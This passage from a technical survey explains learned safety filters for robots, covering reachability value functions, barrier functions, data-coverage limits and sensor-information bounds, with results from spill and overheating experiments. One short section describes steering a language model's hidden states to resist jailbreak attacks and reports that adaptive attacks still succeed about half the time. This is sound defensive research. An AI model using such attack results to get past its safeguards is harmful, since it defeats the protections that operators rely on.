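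These results show that the method can greatly reduce failures that nobody could describe with equations, but the filter still failed in a fifth of the block runs and about a quarter of the bag runs, under conditions close to its training conditions. More recently, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applied the approach to obstacle avoidance on a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot.

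### Smooth corrections

The filter described so far does nothing until the value reaches the threshold, then hands full control to the backup policy, which may stop the robot from finishing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentCBF, which uses the value function as a barrier function and is designed to correct the proposed action only as much as necessary.

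For B to be a barrier function in discrete time, some action must satisfy B(next state) ≥ αB(current state), where α is now a fixed number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.85, the system may lose at most 15 percent of its remaining margin in one step. The exact, undiscounted value function V meets this condition wherever it is nonnegative, because the recursion implies that the best action never lowers it.

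LatentCBF trains a critic Q(z,a) that scores a latent and an action together, then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$Q(z,a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\big(Q(z,\pi(z))-\varepsilon\big),$$

where π is the backup policy. Scoring actions directly makes the search fast. The filter can check 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds, whereas running the world model for each candidate exhausted the computer's memory at 50.

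For this to work, the value has to fall gradually as danger approaches. In the vehicle example, the value is 3 when the vehicle is far away, so α = 0.85 requires a next value of at least 2.55. If the vehicle can choose its speed, it has to approach slowly. Suppose instead that the classifier gives a score of 1 to every position except contact. The value is then 1 for both "far" and "near", and −1 for "too close". Driving from far to near doesn't lower the value, so the barrier filter acts as a switch again, doing nothing until the last moment and then braking fully.

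The original classifier has this problem because its loss penalizes only scores on the wrong side of ±δ, so a bag that is about to spill need not score lower than one lying flat. The critic has a separate problem, which is that its training data include few of the actions that an ordinary controller proposes. Its training runs follow the backup policy, which may never grasp the bag.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues support the first point with a theorem that bounds how steeply the value can change. Let $L_\ell$ and $L_V$ be the largest rates at which the classifier score and the value change between states, and let $L_f$ be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then $L_V$ is at most $L_\ell \max\{1, (1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma L_f)\}$.

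A smooth classifier therefore gives a smooth value function. The paper also concludes the converse, that smooth barriers require smooth classifiers, but an upper bound does not prove this, so the claim rests on the experiments. The condition is also restrictive, because $L_f$ has to be below about 1.005 at γ = 0.995, the discount listed in the paper's training settings. The simulated car, with steps of a tenth of a second, has an $L_f$ of about 1.05 when distances are in metres and angles in radians. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space and that the bound can be weak when objects come into contact.

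### What the changes achieved

LatentCBF makes the classifier smoother with a technique from generative adversarial networks. An extra loss term penalizes classifier slopes that differ from a chosen small value at points on straight lines between safe and failed latents. This needs no new labels, but it adds no information about physical distance. A point halfway between two latents may not correspond to any real scene, and a score halfway between safe and failed doesn't mean the bag is halfway to spilling.

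To improve the critic, the team draws half its simulated runs from the ordinary controller and half from the backup policy.

In a simulation with two obstacles, the smoother classifier cut the largest one-step change in score from 1.2 to 0.17 without losing accuracy. The car avoided a collision in 41 of 100 runs without a filter, 97 with filters using the original classifier, and 100 with filters using the smoother one. The paper reports that steering corrections were on average 45 percent smaller with barrier filtering than with a switching filter using the smoother classifier (1.1 versus 2.0). They were about 27 percent smaller than with a switching filter using the original classifier, which averaged 1.5.

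The robot experiment used the bag of sweets again, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smooth classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, original classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill in these 60 trials, so the improvement was in completing the task. However, the mixed training runs mattered for safety in a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion. The barrier filter failed to prevent spills in 20 percent of those trials when its critic had trained only on the backup policy's runs.

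Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, found similar problems in a different system, which plans arm movements in a seven-dimensional latent space. With one fixed obstacle, a learned barrier succeeded 75.6 percent of the time, 12 percentage points more than the best of 35 tuned classifiers. With random obstacles, its success rate dropped to 33 percent. They attribute the drop to the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and visited different states from the corrected planner.

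### Constraints stated in words

A latent safety filter enforces the constraint that its labels describe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that adding another constraint means computing a new value function. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one critic for many constraints by including a written instruction in its input, such as one naming an object to avoid. A pretrained vision-language model combines the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings into a latent of 2,048 numbers. The critic can then assign different values to the same scene under different instructions.

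In tests on picking and placing objects, wiping a table and stacking blocks, this filter reduced violations and partly transferred to new constraints of the same kinds. Training it still requires a failure function that gives the correct sign for each scene and instruction. Tabbara and colleagues assume that the user supplies this function, which is reasonable for a rule about keeping away from a fixed object but harder to meet for one about spilling or unstable stacks. They also tested eleven vision-language models as possible labelers, using images from a set of 5,000 simulated runs.

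Language makes it easier to specify a constraint, but the filter can't enforce a rule about worn brakes if its latent space doesn't capture brake wear.

### The same construction in a language model

A language model also produces a sequence of latents, since it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state for each token, or word fragment. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applied reachability analysis to these hidden states, and Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use barrier functions in *BarrierSteer*. They train classifiers on hidden states from safe and unsafe responses, then adjust the hidden state during generation when it crosses the learned boundary. They prove that if the barriers are smooth and the difference between consecutive hidden states approximates the local motion well, the adjustment satisfies the barrier inequality.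 Under the assumed dynamics, a hidden state inside the learned safe region then stays there, and one outside moves toward it. This result carries over to the text only if the learned region matches what people consider safe. Tran and colleagues state that it is not a worst-case guarantee and that a single adjustment may not bring the hidden state inside the region. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B, the success rate of nine standard attacks fell from 19.5 percent to zero, but attacks designed to adapt to the defense still succeeded 53 percent of the time.

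### What the construction takes for granted

For a latent safety filter, the sign of V reliably indicates safety only if the recursion is solved correctly, the classifier is right, the latent contains enough information and the world model predicts accurately. Changing single entries in the vehicle example shows how much each condition matters.

Suppose the critic gives "too close" a value of 0.4 when the correct value is −1. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 will then let the vehicle drive on from "near" and hit the wall. Searching for the highest-valued action makes such errors more likely to matter, because the search also tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

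A classifier error can spread to other positions. If the classifier gives contact a score of 1, the recursion also gives "too close" a value of 1. No position then has a negative value, so the filter never intervenes.

Nakamura and colleagues state both conditions. They say their implementation lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors. They add that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

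The requirement for an informative latent is only partly explicit. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues assume that the current observation shows whether a failure has occurred, and they list the learned representation among the reasons LatentCBF has no formal guarantee. But their assumption covers only detection. The recursion also needs a latent that supports prediction, which was missing with the opaque bottle of rice. Mootz and colleagues point out that value functions, barriers and monitors of model error share this limit because they receive only the latent and the action.

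Safety labels can help preserve the necessary information if they influence the encoder. Mootz and colleagues describe designs that add the labels to the world model's training or use them to train a separate encoder. LatentCBF uses the labels to train only the classifier and leaves the encoder unchanged.

The last condition is accurate prediction. If the world model wrongly predicts that braking works from "too close", the value there becomes 1, and the filter lets the vehicle enter a position from which it can't stop. Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behavior. When they replayed an unsafe lift, the filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of new colors but not with stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. They suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance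 but that the world model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves. *When World Models Lie* (2026) is about wrong predictions of this kind.

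## What a fixed dataset leaves undetermined

If Nakamura and colleagues are right about the stiffer bags of M&Ms, more training on the same recordings would not have helped, because the recordings lacked the necessary information. The same problem affects any system whose encoder, world model, classifier and filter are all built from one fixed dataset. The system would be identical in any two worlds that would have produced that dataset, even if an action that is safe in one causes a failure in the other.

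### Two environments with the same recordings

Suppose the vehicle near the wall can also swerve onto the grass beside the road. In one environment the grass covers firm ground, and in the other it hides a ditch. The camera images look the same in both, and no recorded driver swerved.

| Action from "near" | In the recordings? | Firm ground | Hidden ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | yes | stops in time | stops in time |
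| Drive on | yes | hits the wall | hits the wall |
| Swerve | never | gets past the wall | crashes |

A learning method takes the recordings, and perhaps some random numbers, and returns a controller. The recordings are equally likely in both environments, so the method returns the same controller, or the same random mix of controllers, for both. Suppose the returned controller swerves with probability p. The vehicle then crashes with probability p if there is a ditch, and fails to get past the wall with probability 1 − p if the ground is firm. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, and adding recordings from the same drivers doesn't change that.

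A designer who cares only about safety can set p to zero and brake, which works because the recordings contain a safe action. This approach fails if the brakes are worn and every recorded action from "near" ends at the wall. The vehicle can still swerve left or right, but one side has firm ground and the other a ditch, and the recordings don't show which. With no action known to be safe, any controller fails with probability at least one half in one of the two environments.

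A longer latent vector makes no difference, since the encoder is learned from the same recordings. A certificate doesn't help either. One that allows the swerve is invalid in the environment with the ditch, so a certificate valid in both environments must also rule out the swerve on firm ground.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) cites a related result by Amortila and colleagues (2020). Under a weak condition on the data, even infinitely many recordings do not determine the best policy in some decision problems with only two states.

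A designer can avoid the argument's conclusion only by adding an assumption. The designer can restrict the controller to behavior found in the data and assume that this behavior includes a safe policy, or assume that similar states and actions have similar consequences and extrapolate a limited distance from the data.

### Staying within the data

The usual formal version of the first assumption is a bounded density ratio. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the data with state s and action a, and let ν(s,a) be the probability that some policy is in s and takes a at a given step. The condition, which Foster and colleagues call concentrability, is that a finite C satisfies

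$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C$$

for every state, action, step and policy. It is stricter than the coverage condition missing from the LSPC proof, which concerned only the states that one policy visits.

Like the factor B in that condition, C turns an error rate on the data into a bound on the error rate in use. If a danger classifier is wrong on a share e of the data, it is wrong with probability at most C·e at any one step, whatever the policy. With e = 0.001 and C = 16, the bound is 1.6 percent per step. Over 100 steps, the expected number of errors could be as high as 1.6, so even a classifier this accurate could make a mistake in every run.

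Swerving has μ = 0, so the ratio is infinite. Because the condition covers every policy, including reckless ones, the dataset must include the swerve into the ditch. A weaker, more realistic version covers only the policy that the machine will use, but it helps with safety only if the dataset includes a safe response to every situation the policy will meet. As with B, nobody can check either version from the dataset alone.

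Learning a good policy can also take an enormous amount of data, even with good coverage. When there are finitely many states and actions, concentrability ensures that unlimited data would identify the best policy. Foster and colleagues proved how much data may be needed by constructing problems with S states, two actions and C no larger than 16. Even when the learner is given two candidate value functions, one of them correct, every method needs a number of samples at least proportional to the cube root of S. With fewer, its policy can fall short of the best one by a fixed fraction of the largest possible reward.

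A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take about 10³⁰ values. If each were a state, the data requirement would be about the cube root of that, 10¹⁰, up to a constant factor. The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A second theorem covers data that real policies produced, for which the requirement grows roughly as the smallest of the cube root of S, an exponential in C and an exponential in the planning horizon.

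Both theorems concern reward and worst cases, so they do not show that any particular safety filter needs this much data. They do rule out a general guarantee based only on coverage and a correct candidate function. Earlier analyses avoid the dependence on S by also assuming completeness, which means that applying one step of the value recursion to any candidate function gives another candidate. Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single candidate function can break this assumption.

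### Extrapolating a limited distance

The other assumption limits how fast things can change between recorded points. A function h is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Suppose every state of interest lies within ε of a sample, and h is at least m at each sample. Then for any state x with nearest sample $x_i$,

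$$h(x)\ \ge\ h(x_i)-L\,\|x-x_i\|\ \ge\ m-L\varepsilon.$$

h is nonnegative everywhere in the region if the margin m is at least L times the sample spacing ε. With L = 2 and a spacing of 0.1, a margin of 0.2 is enough.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use this argument to learn a barrier function with a proof. They assume that the equations of motion are known and that an expert has supplied safe states together with the actions taken there. The region they want to certify consists of small balls around those states. They then fit a function h that meets three requirements:

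1. At expert states well inside the region, h exceeds a positive margin.
2. In a thin layer around the region, h is below a negative margin. A computer can generate these points, so nobody has to visit them.
3. At each expert state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier inequality with room to spare.

If each margin is at least the relevant Lipschitz constant times the relevant spacing, all three properties extend to the points between the samples, and the function is a valid barrier function on the region. The layer in the second requirement is where the expert's data end, and it need not be dangerous. The method therefore extrapolates only over short distances.

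Robey and colleagues checked every condition for a system with two state variables. The samples were about 0.017 apart and the margin on h was 0.1, which allows h to change by up to 6 per unit of distance. The margin on the barrier inequality was only 0.01, which allows the quantity it bounds to change by up to 0.6 per unit of distance. The physical constraint required both coordinates to be at most 1, but the certified set was only a ring around the circles the expert had followed, with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. In simulation, trajectories that began well outside the ring moved into it, but the proof does not cover them.

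The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each coordinate has a range of 1, a spacing of 0.1 requires about 10 samples per coordinate, or about 10ᵈ samples in d dimensions. The recording times below assume ten samples per second, each in a place not already covered.

| Space to cover | Dimensions | Samples | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 3 | 1,000 | under 2 minutes |
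| Two aircraft in a plane | 6 | 1 million | 28 hours |
| Seven-joint arm, with positions and speeds | 14 | 10¹⁴ | about 300,000 years |
| The car's latent space | 544 | 10⁵⁴⁴ | out of the question |

The last row is too pessimistic in one respect, because the car's images depend on only three numbers. Its real latents therefore occupy a thin surface inside the 544-dimensional space, and a few thousand samples might cover that surface if the encoder is smooth. Robey and colleagues similarly note that expert demonstrations concentrate on a small part of the state space. But a proof based on such samples holds only while the machine stays in the region they cover.

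The Lipschitz constant is hard to establish. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the simplest upper bound, the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, is very loose. The third requirement also involves the slope of h, and the only general method Robey and colleagues knew of for that requirement was to sample after training, which can miss a steep spot.

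An engineer can inspect a network to bound its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. For an unknown physical system, recordings give only a lower limit on this constant, so an upper limit has to come from another source. For example, if two recorded points 0.1 apart are both comfortably safe, the road between them could be smooth or have a narrow pothole. When a robot hits something, its speed can change almost instantly, so any valid constant may be too large to use.

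Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, relax the requirement of exact equations by allowing imperfect models of the motion and sensors. They learn control laws from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. Someone must still supply a bound on each model's error, and the conditions again involve data density and Lipschitz constants.

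### Hazards without labels

The two-environment argument applies to constraints as well as to motion. Suppose one rule forbids only touching the wall, and another also forbids entering a cycle lane. If no driver entered the lane, or if some did but the annotators marked only contact with the wall, the labels are the same under both rules. Any classifier or encoder trained with these labels is therefore also the same under both rules.

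The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the recordings show vehicles in the cycle lane, someone can label them. An encoder trained to reconstruct whole images may already have kept the lane in its latent, but training only on the wall labels does not reward keeping it. If no vehicle entered the lane, the recordings contain no examples of this violation to label.

Even correct labels may not help if the world model fails to predict the violation. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model for a car that had to avoid a grey disc and a purple rectangle, using data that never showed the car entering the rectangle. When they simulated driving into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A classifier that recognized the rectangle perfectly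 would have detected no violation, because the simulated car never stayed inside it.

### What safe demonstrations reveal

Many datasets contain no failures, since companies prefer to record competent operators. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the operators' constraint from what they avoided even when it would have earned more reward. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that this procedure recovers the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure set itself.

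They first prove that safe demonstrations alone cannot show whether the expert's constraint is to avoid the failure set or to avoid the tube. A policy that never fails can never enter the tube, because entering it leads to failure. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. The two constraints therefore allow exactly the same policies, so an expert with a given goal behaves identically under either one.

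In the four-position vehicle example, safe drivers visit "far" and "near" but never "too close" or "contact". An observer cannot tell whether they were avoiding both of those positions or only contact with the wall.

Qadri and colleagues then show which of the two sets an idealized learner returns. The learner compares the expert with an unconstrained policy that pursues the same reward with some randomness, and scores each state by

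$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the free policy goes and the expert never does. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, those states are exactly the tube.

That condition matters a lot, because drivers who keep to the right-hand lane out of habit make the left-hand lane look forbidden. Recording many different tasks helps because it gives the drivers reasons to go to more places. Qadri and colleagues simulated a car avoiding a disc, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned sets resembled the tubes they computed from the equations, and they attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations covered poorly.

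For a filter on the same machine, the tube is more useful than the failure set because it already accounts for unavoidable failure. But it can be too restrictive for a different machine. In the simulation, an agile car could turn at up to 1.5 radians per second and a sluggish one at only 0.7, and the sluggish car had a larger tube around the same disc. A constraint learned from the sluggish car therefore keeps the agile one out of places where it would be safe.

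The opposite transfer can be dangerous. Drivers with good brakes make "near" look safe, so a filter for a vehicle with worn brakes can't take their boundary as final. The engineer can instead treat the learned set as a region to avoid and recompute which states lead into it with worn brakes. A lemma from Qadri and colleagues suggests that this gives exactly the right boundary, although they warn that it makes a less agile machine overcautious when the demonstrations came from a moderately agile one. A less agile machine that can avoid failure never enters its own tube, and the learned set lies inside that tube, so avoiding the learned set shouldn't make the machine overcautious.

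As future work, they propose learning constraints from several machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. This would remove states that are dangerous for only some machines, which would bring the learned constraint closer to the failure set.

### Hidden reasons for recorded actions

Recordings can mislead even about an action that they contain many times, if the person who chose the action knew something that the dataset omits. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give an abstract example that fits a road that is dry half the time and icy the other half. ("Latent variable" in their title means a hidden cause, such as ice, not the output of an encoder.) Driving fast is always safe on the dry road but safe only 10 percent of the time on ice. The drivers can feel the ice and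 never drive fast on it, but the dataset doesn't record the ice.

Every fast drive in the data is therefore safe, so the estimated safety of driving fast is 100 percent, and a million more recordings would give the same estimate. But a controller that cannot detect ice drives fast on both kinds of road, so its true safety is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 percent. As in the two-environment problem, nobody recorded driving fast on ice, but here you can't see the gap in the data because driving fast looks well covered.

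Jing and Nakahira build a certificate for such cases. It uses a reference policy π and the probability Q(x,u) that a run stays safe to its end if the controller takes action u now and follows π afterwards. An action is allowed if

$$Q(x,u)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{u'\sim\pi}\big[Q(x,u')\big],$$

that is, if it is at least as safe as what π would do on average. Some action always qualifies, because the best one cannot be worse than the average. Each allowed action keeps the expected probability of a safe finish from falling. If that probability starts above 1 − ε, then at least a share 1 − ε of runs finish without a violation.

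The certificate can only preserve safety, so π must already be safe enough from the starting state. It also assumes that, given the recorded state, the hidden cause is independent of earlier events. Patches of ice that depend on position and change at random could satisfy this assumption, but worn brakes would not because they stay worn.

Finally, Q must describe what happens when the controller acts without knowing the hidden cause, and the raw data give the wrong answer. One solution that Jing and Nakahira describe needs a recorded mediator, a quantity through which the action has its entire effect. For a brake pedal, this might be the pressure m in the brake lines. Ice influences how hard drivers press and how the vehicle moves, but not how much pressure a given press produces. The probability of reaching the next state x′ is then

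$$P(x'\mid x,\text{choose }u)=\sum_m P(m\mid x,u)\sum_{u'}P(u'\mid x)\,P(x'\mid x,u',m).$$

Every term on the right can be estimated from the recordings. The formula works because pressure varies a little by accident. Sometimes a careful driver on ice presses hard and gets the pressure of a light press, and those runs show what light braking does on ice. If a given press always produced the same pressure, the data would lack the necessary combinations of u′ and m, and the formula would be unusable. So this method also needs coverage, along with causal assumptions that nobody can fully check against recordings that omit the hidden cause.

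In a simulation with changing speed limits and unrecorded slipperiness, the certificate kept the safety probability above the 80 percent target, while a barrier method that used the raw statistics did not. But Jing and Nakahira gave their method a correct Q-function, so the experiment does not show how well Q can be learned from misleading data.

### Safeguards against unfamiliar situations

Three recent methods try to make a learned filter more cautious where it has little data. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, change how the barrier function is trained. At each safe state in the dataset, they sample random actions, predict the resulting states, and train the barrier function to take lower values at them. Other terms in the loss keep the value high at states that the data show to be safe. Unfamiliar states should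 end up with lower values, so that the filter steers away from them.

In a navigation task with overhead images, two controllers that imitate recorded behavior were each run 50 times with each filter and 50 times without one. On average, they collided in 29 percent of runs without a filter, 11 percent with an ordinary learned barrier and none with the conservative one. They reached the goal in 95 percent of runs without a filter, 73 percent with the ordinary barrier and 90 percent with the conservative one. With a third, hand-designed controller, the conservative filter still allowed collisions in 4 percent of runs. In a swimming task with a speed limit, the conservative filter cut the average normalized cost over five controllers from 1.49 to 0.59, although one controller remained over the limit. The ordinary barrier raised the average to 2.34.

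Tabbara and Sibai give no formal guarantee. Their method has no separate uncertainty estimate, so the lowered barrier value has to serve as one. That value must be negative at every dangerous unfamiliar state, and the learned dynamics must correctly predict where the sampled actions lead. If the model wrongly predicts that a swerve ends on the road, training lowers the barrier value of the wrong state.

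Seo and colleagues estimate uncertainty directly in a filter called UNISafe. They train several networks to predict the next latent and measure how much they disagree, in a way meant to separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. A transition with disagreement u above a threshold ε counts as a failure, just like a spill. The score that enters the reachability recursion becomes

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

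where κ is a positive scaling constant. The recursion then finds backup actions that avoid both recognized failures and unfamiliar transitions. It matters that u depends on the action as well as the latent, because a world model can respond to a strange action by predicting a perfectly ordinary next latent, as with the purple rectangle.

The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The "Successes only" version was trained on data without any failures and relies on unfamiliarity alone.

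| Filter | Failed | Finished safely | Ran out of time | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Successes only | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe failed about a third less often than the ordinary latent filter but intervened five times as often, and it still failed in one run out of five. Seo and colleagues also tried two conservative training methods, related to Tabbara and Sibai's, that use no uncertainty estimate. These failed in 33 and 41 percent of runs. Evidently, giving unfamiliar actions lower values is not enough in some tasks.

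Conformal calibration sets the threshold and limits how often the filter raises a false alarm on new runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition, since the calibration set contains none. To limit those misses, one has to assume that the networks disagree whenever their prediction is dangerously wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions, and that the separate networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

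*When World Models Lie* shows this assumption failing. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks were all trained on the same normal drives, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

Their alternative compares each predicted latent with the encoder's latent for the next observation. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find inside the ball. When the predictions are good, the ball is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered away in time. In 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the method also handled delayed camera images best. Of the throws that would otherwise have missed, it rescued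 twice as many as the strongest competing filter.

The accompanying theorem bounds how often the true error exceeds the radius. With the settings of the simulated arm experiment, the bound is 0.3 + 17/T for a run of T steps, and it holds with probability at least 95 percent. In a 100-step run, the error could therefore exceed the radius up to 47 percent of the time, including just before a failure. The theorem also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own recovery actions can violate this requirement, and they state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

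To rely on its uncertainty estimate, this method must assume that recent errors indicate the size of the next one, and that a dangerous error shows up in the latent early enough to act on. A slippery zone gives some warning before the obstacle, but the vehicle that has never swerved gets no warning because its first prediction error comes when it is already on the grass.

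## What the sensors never show

Recordings can contain every relevant action and still lack something that safety depends on, because no sensor measured it. On the icy road, the drivers felt the ice, but the dataset didn't include it. The problem can persist while the machine runs. If a full bottle and an empty one look identical to the camera, a controller that uses only the images has to treat them alike, however much data it was trained on.

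### Why no encoder can fill the gap

If two physical states have produced the same observations so far, after the same actions, an encoder that receives only this history computes the same latent for both. Mootz and colleagues conclude that adding a second encoder for the safety filter can recover information the first encoder dropped, but not information missing from the observations.

Information theory extends this to sensors that give partial clues. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about an unknown Y in bits, and the mutual information

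$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

is the average amount by which learning X reduces it. Let Y be a fact about safety, X the history of observations and actions, and Z the latent that the encoder computes from X. The data-processing inequality says that processing cannot increase what the history reveals about safety:

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X).$$

A latent Z cannot contain more information about Y than the sensor data X does, as long as Z depends on Y only through X. This holds for every encoder, including one that adds random noise. If half of all bottles are full, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether any given bottle is full. If the images do not depend on the contents, they provide zero bits about them, and so does any latent computed from the images. More training cannot add the missing information, because it changes the function that the encoder computes but not its input.

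Missing information also limits how well any controller can perform. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, proved a bound that holds however a controller works and however much computation it uses. For a single decision that succeeds or fails, let q be the best success rate without any sensor. With a sensor whose reading o provides I(o;s) bits about the state s, the success rate is at most the largest p for which

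$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \le\ I(o;s).$$

The vehicle with worn brakes can swerve left or right, but one side hides a ditch. Guessing avoids the ditch half the time. A sensor that provides 0.15 bits of information about which side is safe can raise this to at most 72 percent, and a sensor that correctly identifies the safe side 72 percent of the time reaches that limit.

The bound can be loose because I(o;s) counts everything the sensor reveals about the state. A camera that also records the shape of the clouds provides many bits, so the bound allows perfect success even if the camera can't detect the ditch. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, tighten such bounds for longer tasks by using the fact that good control keeps the state within a small region, where a sensor provides less information.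 On a simple linear problem with a known answer, their lower bound reached over 80 percent of the optimal cost at moderate sensor noise. Both methods require a model of the motion and the sensor, which data-driven control often lacks.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Entropy and mutual information give exact definitions of the estimation gap and the prediction gap that Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy described.

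Write $\eta_t$ for the history up to time t, $x_t$ for the true state and $F_t$ for whether the system is in failure. There is an estimation gap if $H(F_t\mid\eta_t)>0$, so that the history does not settle whether the system is safe now. There is a prediction gap if, for some planned sequence of k actions,

$$I(F_{t+k};\,x_t\mid \eta_t)>0,$$

meaning that someone who knew the true state could forecast the result of those actions better than someone who knew only the history. Comparing the two forecasts leaves out randomness that nobody could predict. A system can have both gaps, but the bottle of rice has only a prediction gap, since rice on the plate is plain to see.

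The wax experiment first appeared in 2025 under the title *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, and a 2026 revision added the rice.

### The pan of wax

In the wax experiment, a Franka robot arm could move the pan only up and down above the hotplate. It carried an ordinary color camera and an infrared camera. The team recorded 180 runs under human control, some safe and some unsafe, and used 140 for training and 40 for evaluation. The wax counted as overheating whenever its average brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The color image gave some evidence of overheating, because overheated wax had usually begun to melt visibly.

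The team trained three world models and computed a latent safety filter in each, using the reachability recursion described earlier. The first model received and reconstructed only color images. The second received and reconstructed both color and infrared images. The third received only color images but had to reconstruct both kinds. The team tested each filter in 20 trials. In each trial, the ordinary controller held the pan over the hotplate, so the filter had to detect the danger and lift the pan.

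| Input on the robot | Images reconstructed in training | 16-step predictions correct | Pan lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | 83% | 15% of trials |
| Color and infrared | Color and infrared | 98% | consistently |
| Color | Color and infrared | 90% | 100% of trials |

The camera-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, or 15 percent. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its lift rate runs from 4 to 39 percent, still far below the other two.

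The camera-only filter failed mostly because it chose the wrong response, not because it detected the danger late. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.59, well below the limit, although the timing varied widely. Its world model then wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. If lifting and holding both appear to end in failure, the recursion gives the backup policy no reason to lift.

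The prediction errors show how easily a test could miss this. In forecasts 16 steps ahead, the camera-only model labeled an unsafe outcome safe in 1.9 percent of cases, about the same as the 2.0 percent for the model with infrared. But false alarms made up 14.8 percent of the camera-only model's forecasts, compared with 0.4 percent for the model with infrared. A false alarm about the only way out can cause the failure, though engineers often treat false alarms as only a nuisance.

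A simulated version of the task shows another wrong response. A vehicle heats up while it is on a hot patch, but it looks burnt in the color images only after it leaves. When the vehicle started at rest on the patch, the filter with infrared input drove it off before it overheated, while the color-only filter kept it there. Only leaving could produce an image labeled as a failure, so the recursion in the color-only filter's latent space favored staying, even though the vehicle kept heating up.

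### The opaque bottle

For the rice experiment, the team trained one world model on camera images alone and another on camera images plus readings from a touch sensor in the gripper that responds to the bottle's weight.

The filter here tests one proposed motion at a time instead of using the reachability recursion. A learned controller proposes about one second of motion, the world model predicts eight frames of the result, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill in each. If the highest estimate is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the motion and plans again; otherwise it holds still. The team set each threshold by conformal calibration, allowing at most a 12 percent chance of accepting a motion that causes a spill.

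The resulting thresholds were 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without it. The camera-only threshold had to be that low because the classifier had given some of the calibration spills a probability near zero. At the same rate of spills, the filter with touch allowed 60 percent of harmless pours, compared with 18 percent for the camera-only filter.

A better classifier could not improve the camera-only filter much. If the images contain no clue about the contents, the filter's scores have the same distribution for full and empty bottles that move in the same way. So if it accepts 12 percent of the tilts that spill rice, it also accepts 12 percent of the same tilts with an empty bottle. The measured rate is 18 percent, which is not far above this. Calibration still controls how often the robot spills, but it makes the robot refuse most of the harmless pours.

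### Measuring what an observation reveals

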